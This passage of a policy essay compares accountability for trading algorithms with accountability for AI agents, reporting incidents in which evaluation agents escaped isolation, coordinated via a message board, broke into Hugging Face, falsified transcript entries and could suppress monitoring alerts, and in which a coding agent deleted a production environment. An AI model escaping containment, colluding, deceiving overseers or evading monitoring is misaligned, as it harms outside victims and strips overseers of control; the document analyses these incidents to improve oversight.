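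Knight's compliance record strongly supports the criticism that oversight duties can produce paperwork without protection. The firm's first review under the Market Access Rule mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls left out an important trading desk until July 2012. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certification, supported by certifications from eight senior employees, that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certification defective because it did not state that the controls complied. The wording was an honest drafting mistake, and the chief executive believed the firm was complying.

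Nine people had signed their names to controls that could not stop the router. Their signatures may not have helped because they covered the whole system of controls, while the decisions that caused the failure concerned one server and one piece of old code. The later EU rule on recording who made and who approved each software change addresses that kind of mistake much more directly. The SEC thought that a written procedure requiring a simple double-check could have prevented the event.

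Knight's case is also a problem for the deterrence model and for advocates of direct liability. The loss fell mainly on Knight itself, so the tracing probability was in effect 100%, yet the firm went without a second technician's check that would have cost almost nothing. Knight had been warned in October 2011, when leftover test data caused a loss of nearly $7.5 million, but it fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send wrong orders. Nobody seems to have estimated the risk, and a company can't respond to a risk it hasn't noticed. One failure doesn't show, however, how many other brokers checked their servers because they feared such a loss.

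The Knight case supports the stop button more strongly, because forty-five minutes is long enough for a person to disconnect a router. But Knight had no procedures for when staff should do so. If the loss grew evenly, at about $10 million a minute, disconnecting the router in the fifth minute would have saved about $400 million. Giving a named person clear authority to use the kill switch would plausibly have helped far more than the nine signatures. An automatic limit would have stopped the losses sooner, leaving that person little to save.

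In its first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the firm had lost. The order also required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and controls.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion, according to the FCA. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended. Malay Mail (2024) reports that the error caused a sharp fall in European stocks.

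By then, the EU regulation and its British version had applied for more than four years, so the law required Citigroup to limit the value of orders. Warnings appeared on the trader's screen, but according to Better Regulation, poor design let the trader override them.

ESMA's briefing distinguishes this kind of control, a soft block, from a hard block, which would have worked. A soft block warns the trader, who can dismiss the warning, while a hard block stops the order. The trader may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. A soft block is a poor final safeguard because it relies on the person who has just made the mistake to catch it.

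The trader eventually canceled the order, after the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had received. The intervention worked because the algorithm was designed to sell slowly. If it had tried to sell everything at once, the trader would have had much less left to cancel. A speed limit and a stop button therefore work better together than separately. The furniture maker's overseer pressed stop in the fifth minute. If the agent had been limited to ten orders a minute, it would have placed about 50 by then.

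Two years later the PRA fined Citigroup £33.9 million and the FCA fined it £27.8 million, for failings between April 2018 and May 2022. The PRA had reduced its fine by 30% because Citigroup agreed to settle. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists breaches of general duties of care and risk management, and of the specific rule on algorithmic trading. This was the PRA's first enforcement action under that rule, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the PRA.

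Like TSB's former chief information officer, Citigroup was fined for weak preparation rather than a slow reaction. But the fines came after a public accident, by which time the failings had lasted four years. A firm with equally weak controls and better luck might not have been fined.

### What supervisors found when they looked

Two FCA reviews give a broader picture than these accidents. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) draws on visits to trading firms, investment banks and investment managers. Every firm had controls in the main areas that Article 15 covers, but some were much cruder than others. One firm might set a single limit for the whole day, while another might set separate limits for each share and each 15-minute period. Some firms set limits so far above their normal trading that the limits would seldom have stopped anything.

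Documentation and compliance oversight were weaker. The FCA often found that firms had documented decisions poorly, and these firms struggled to show that anyone had properly examined an algorithm before approving it. Compliance staff at some smaller firms took part throughout development but lacked the knowledge to challenge the developers, while those at some larger firms were not fully involved.

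The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate limits on outgoing orders. Their yearly self-assessments were better than in 2018, and most kept complete lists of their algorithms, often with each owner's name. However, some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the limits, and some had out-of-date policies. Compliance staff at some firms still knew too little about the technology to question how the algorithms traded.

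The FCA asked two of the ten firms for formal assurances, called attestations. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, the FCA added that it had made no further data requests since completing the review. The reply came only about a month after the review appeared, so it is weak evidence of how firmly the FCA will follow up.

The two reviews are not enough evidence to credit the 2018 rules with the improvement between them. The FCA visited the first group before the rules took effect, and those firms already had the main controls. They may have installed them in anticipation of the rules, under earlier guidelines, or to protect their own money. The second group also contained no investment banks or investment managers, and a firm whose main business is algorithmic trading probably understands it better than an investment manager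 that uses it occasionally.

European supervisors examined firms' trading limits in 2024, after an error by Citigroup set off a flash crash in Nordic markets in May 2022. ESMA reports that most firms had such limits in place, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". Its briefing is not binding, and parts of it address known problems. For example, to prevent loops, ESMA expects a firm that splits a large order into small ones to check their running total against the original, which Knight had failed to do fourteen years before the briefing.

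### A study of the Market Access Rule

The United States offers better evidence on cause and effect because parts of its Market Access Rule took effect on different dates. The duty to keep a written description of controls began in July 2011, and the duty to check orders automatically against credit and capital limits began on 30 November.

*Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the November change. Before it, some very fast traders could send orders through a broker's connection without passing these checks. They could profit by trading against a dealer's price after news arrived but before the dealer could update it. Dealers cover such losses by charging everyone a little more. The new checks delayed orders slightly, which drove some of the fastest strategies out of the market. Dealers had more time to change their prices, and trading became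 cheaper for everyone else.

The rule had small effects. According to the *Internet Appendix to "Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity"*, which covers 120 stocks over four months, the average price movement against the dealer in the second after a trade fell by 0.004% of the share price, or about 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. No similar change occurred around the same date a year later, so seasonal variation does not explain the drop. Trading conditions also improved for small and medium American stocks compared with similar Canadian ones, which the rule did not cover.

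This is good evidence that an automatic check can change a market within weeks. The change came from a delay in the software and would presumably have happened even if no one had expected to be held accountable. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the cost of trading, not the number of erroneous orders, so the study does not establish that the rule prevented accidents. Knight's failure came eight months after the automatic checks became mandatory, and the broker had not connected its limits to its orders.

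### How much credit belongs to accountability

Automatic limits probably account for most of whatever safety the trading rules have achieved. At Citigroup, an automatic control blocked more than half of the mistaken order, while a warning that depended on a person failed. At Knight, senior people had certified the controls, but this made no difference because no limit applied between the router and the market. The FCA's 2025 review is consistent with this, as all ten firms had adequate limits, including those that had not recorded who was responsible for them.

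Defenders of oversight duties can answer that somebody has to choose the limit. A cap on order value protects nobody if a firm sets it at $200 billion to avoid interruptions, and the limits that the FCA criticised in 2018 had much the same fault. Traders dislike blocked orders, which gives them a reason to want high limits, so ESMA expects risk and compliance staff to help traders set them. A named owner who has to justify the number to a supervisor might well choose a lower one. None of the reviews tested this, but a supervisor could. ESMA expects firms to count how often each limit blocks an order, and the supervisor could compare those counts, and the errors that got through, at firms with and without a clearly responsible owner.

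Even so, trading gives little support to the defence's central claim that a duty to provide a stop leads companies to build better safeguards of their own accord. EU lawmakers explicitly required price limits, volume limits and throttles alongside the kill function. If they had required only a kill function and a responsible person, trading might offer better evidence of whether those are enough. The rules do show that a legislature can require specific safeguards by law, at least where the dangerous action is easy to count.

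### What differs for AI agents

Buying screws is like buying shares in that each order has a price and a quantity, and a programmer can limit both. Many other agents edit files, answer customers or change system settings, and these actions have no common measure to limit. A throttle that stops an agent after 50 repetitions doesn't help if the first action deletes a database. For these agents, a company would have to restrict which actions they can take or require approval for irreversible ones.

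Trading firms are also unusually easy to observe. They need a licence, so the supervisor knows who they are, and the FCA can require a description of a firm's algorithmic strategies within 14 days. Exchanges and brokers keep their own copies of each order, and the firm must regularly reconcile its logs with theirs. If a firm deleted or altered an order, the mismatch would be detectable. The furniture maker needs no licence to run a purchasing agent. Its suppliers have copies of the orders they received, but nobody outside the two companies has a record of how the agent read the price list.

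Responsibility for bought-in software is simpler in trading too. ESMA holds a trading firm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the rules when it uses another company's algorithm, and expects it to be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. Applied to the purchasing agent, this would make the furniture maker answer for software it didn't write. A trading firm has specialists who can demand test results from a supplier and understand them, though the FCA found in 2025 that some firms had limited knowledge of how their bought-in algorithms had been developed. A furniture maker would be far less able to assess the software it buys. The AI Act gives the provider duties of its own, which suits agents better because only the software company could easily have found the error with units.

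ESMA notes that trading algorithms that use AI do not currently count as high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 will not apply to them. The trading rules will continue to govern them, and experience with these algorithms may show whether fixed limits still work when the software learns. ESMA is concerned that small adjustments could add up to a major untested change to an algorithm.

The biggest difference between trading and AI agents may be who loses money. Knight's faulty orders gave some investors worse prices and others better ones, but Knight took a loss that nearly destroyed it. Trading firms therefore have a strong reason to install limits whatever the law requires, which may be why the FCA found limits in place before the rules took effect. The company that sold the purchasing agent lost nothing on the night of the 6,000 orders, so a rule that appears to work in trading could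 achieve less for agents.

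## What AI companies did after their agents caused harm

Few AI companies have had to explain publicly how their own agents harmed an outsider. The fullest account comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, it was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but hundreds of them got online and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

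The agents worked faster than anyone could follow, but the problem had been growing for more than six weeks. People at OpenAI therefore had time to stop it, unlike the furniture maker's overseer.

### The warnings before the break-in

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives this sequence:

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The warning did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
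| 27 June | An alert led responders to the evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server | They took the server offline, fixed the flaws they knew of and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The leaders in charge of incident response still did not know what the message board meant | Evaluations resumed |
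| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

On 27 June the on-call staff had received an alert, had diagnosed the problem correctly, and had two weeks to act. OpenAI's account of that day does not include their reasons for responding as they did, or whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves.

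OpenAI described these warnings differently in two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post, says they "should have", which comes closer to admitting negligence.

After OpenAI decided to stop, it took days to find everything it had to shut down. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down the whole family of research models behind most of the attack, but it then found another version, which it shut down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. It is now building a tool that can halt every evaluation of a given type. The delay supports the defenders' case for a register of agents, and a stop drill in June might well have exposed the problem.

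### What METR could reconstruct

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents left for one another. The investigators worked out from these that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, and they identified the agent that started the board.

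The records lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had lied.

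Even so, the record of what the agents did was very good. METR learned much less about the people, because its agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test itself. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how OpenAI had investigated and responded, so METR had no mandate to find out why the evaluation continued after 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing important without an explanation in the text.

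A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* called for access like the NTSB's, and for legislation if companies refuse. The comparison is apt because the NTSB's investigation of the Uber crash in Arizona examined the company's staffing and safety culture as well as the car's data, and the equivalent facts about OpenAI are still mostly missing.

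### An owner for each evaluation

OpenAI describes the people involved by function: an internal team, on-call staff, responders, leaders. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, compares this incident with others at Anthropic and Google, and finds that different teams and outside companies each held part of the picture. The paper proposes four named roles for every high-risk evaluation:

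- a programme owner at the AI company, who is accountable for the evaluation;
- an environment owner at whoever runs the test;
- a security lead, who checks the isolation and has authority to stop the run; and
- an incident lead, who preserves evidence, notifies those affected and coordinates repairs.

Beforehand, the owners would sign a record of the approved targets, the conditions for stopping and who is responsible for what. After an incident, they could restart only after testing that the correction dealt with the cause.

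The restart rule might have mattered most at OpenAI. On 7 July the company had fixed the flaws it knew about without understanding why its agents were attacking the server. Someone who had to sign for the restart would have had a reason to ask why, and might have heard about the message board, but they might have signed anyway. Raftari has not tested the proposal and makes no finding about legal liability. But each signature would cover a single evaluation, unlike the nine at Knight Capital.

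Raftari accepts that an owner can't prevent harm in a test when it happens before they can be alerted and stop it. For those cases, the paper proposes that software hold the action until it has been checked against the approved scope.

Owners also need complete records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation sessions and in July disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It found a fourth, from January, only after examining sessions that the first review had left out.

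### Amazon blames user error

Amazon, by contrast, attributed a smaller failure to "user error" rather than AI. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, its coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026. Amazon replied that the interruption affected a single service, which shows customers their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It said the error occurred because the engineer using Kiro had broader permissions than expected.

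That explanation may be accurate, but it puts the engineer in the moral crumple zone. Someone at Amazon had granted those permissions, and someone had let an agent use them without a second person's approval. Amazon now requires another engineer to review access to production systems, which suggests that its controls were part of the problem. California's AB 316 wouldn't prevent this kind of explanation, because Amazon blamed the user, not the AI.

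### California's case against OpenAI

No one has publicly blamed an individual at OpenAI for the break-in. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November 2026, leaving room to add other defendants later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

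California alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed the earlier warnings, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. No court has ruled on the allegations.

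California and OpenAI disagree about who discovered the attack. California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day.

California has also had trouble getting internal records. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the case goes ahead, the court can order OpenAI to hand over more, and the public may learn who decided what on 27 June and 7 July.

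### The laws already in force

Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply yet, but the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of these developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, have signed a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. Two of its commitments resemble parts of an accountability infrastructure.

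The commitment on responsibility requires a company to define who oversees, manages, monitors and independently checks systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from its models, at every level from the board to the operational teams. The company must also give those people enough resources. The commitment does not require an owner for each evaluation. A company could comply even if its leaders had not heard what their staff had seen, as happened at OpenAI in early July.

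Under the commitment on serious incidents, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI's deadline would have been about 25 July. However, the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, so OpenAI could have argued that they did not cover the research model that did most of the damage, which it never meant to release. That argument probably would not have covered the whole incident, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a commercial product. The AI Office does not have to publish such reports.

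The Code also offers little help with the kind of failure that occurred. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it recognises risks from interactions between agents but gives no guidance on how to reduce them or whether the model's developer is responsible.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. An incident can also count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows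 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would probably have been reportable only under the deception rule.

Neither the AI Office nor California appears to have announced a penalty under these rules by early December 2026. The AI Office could not fine these developers at the time of the break-in because its power to do so began on 2 August. California's suit relies on older laws, although the state's unfair competition law can also cover breaches of other statutes, possibly including SB 53.

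### Why the companies changed

The table lists the most likely reason for each change. These reasons are judgments rather than findings, because most of the evidence comes from the companies' own statements.

| Change | When | Likeliest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon requires peer review for production access | After December 2025 | Its own engineers |
| OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in | 21 July 2026 | Reputation |
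| OpenAI pauses training and delays a model | July and August | Its own security and safety staff |
| OpenAI agrees to an outside investigation | 29 July | Reputation, perhaps with legal advice |
| Anthropic reviews its tests and tightens them | July to September | Reputation or safety staff; the evidence cannot tell |
| OpenAI extends monitoring and sets rules for stopping | By 26 August | Its own security and safety staff |
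| Google confirms that Gemini entered three organisations' systems | September | Reputation, after press enquiries |
| OpenAI announces four outside evaluators | 16 November | The evidence cannot tell |

The lawsuit cannot have prompted most of OpenAI's changes, because they came months earlier. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report and oversight by a board committee. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general demanded more details in August, and that Alabama then issued a subpoena. But OpenAI may well have expected from the start to end up in court. Its outside lawyers retained some of the experts who investigated the break-in, a common way to keep such work confidential in litigation.

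OpenAI had little hope of keeping its role secret, because Hugging Face had announced the incident on 16 July and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Raftari recounts that Gemini entered the three organisations' systems during tests in May, and that Google did not initially disclose this because it judged the companies had suffered no damage. Google confirmed the incidents to reporters in September. The difference between the two companies' cases fits the role that the probability of being traced plays in the deterrence model, though two cases are not many.

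The pause in training is harder to explain by fear of penalties. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. These delays must have cost far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. OpenAI also had a reason to protect itself, because by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Concern about customers probably mattered less, since the break-in did not affect their data or OpenAI's products.

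The new rules for stopping runs address what went wrong on 27 June. OpenAI is defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI now also requires evaluations of its most capable models to use software that reads the agents' written reasoning. It already used such software on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have paged security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the software using what it learned from the incident.

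The outside evaluators are the change most likely to reflect legal pressure. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced them on the day California sued. OpenAI could hardly have arranged four evaluators in a day, but California had been investigating since the attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). OpenAI may have been trying to head off the suit, or may have planned the evaluators anyway.

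Pressure from customers or the press does not explain well why Amazon introduced peer review. The company said that no customer had asked about the interruption and that it added safeguards to learn from the event, but its statement is the only evidence for this.

### Deterrence before the break-in and accountability after it

OpenAI faced plenty of legal risk when its staff let the evaluation continue. SB 53 and AB 316 had applied for almost six months. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida had sued the company and its chief executive personally on 1 June, with claims including negligence and strict liability. But that suit concerned ChatGPT and gave nobody a particular reason to worry about an internal test.

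The break-in is therefore good evidence that general legal exposure does not always make a company act on a warning. It is weaker evidence about the defenders' full proposal, because no public account shows that anyone had to sign for the evaluation or expected to answer for continuing it. Successful deterrence would also be hard to see, because a company that stopped a dangerous test in time would have had no incident to disclose.

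Accountability worked much better afterwards, largely because the victim kept its own records and went public. Within six weeks, OpenAI had admitted its part, paused expensive work, let outsiders read its transcripts and begun rewriting its rules for stopping. It is less clear whether this has made its agents safer. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If an agent can prevent an alert, a rule that staff must act within 30 minutes of one does not help.

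OpenAI's openness has also been used against it. California cites the October disclosure and OpenAI's own research on how hard capable models are to supervise. This resembles the risk of self-monitoring that Arlen described. METR shared this worry, and acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about the report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR calls on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A legal duty to report would give companies less choice about what to reveal, but SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident.
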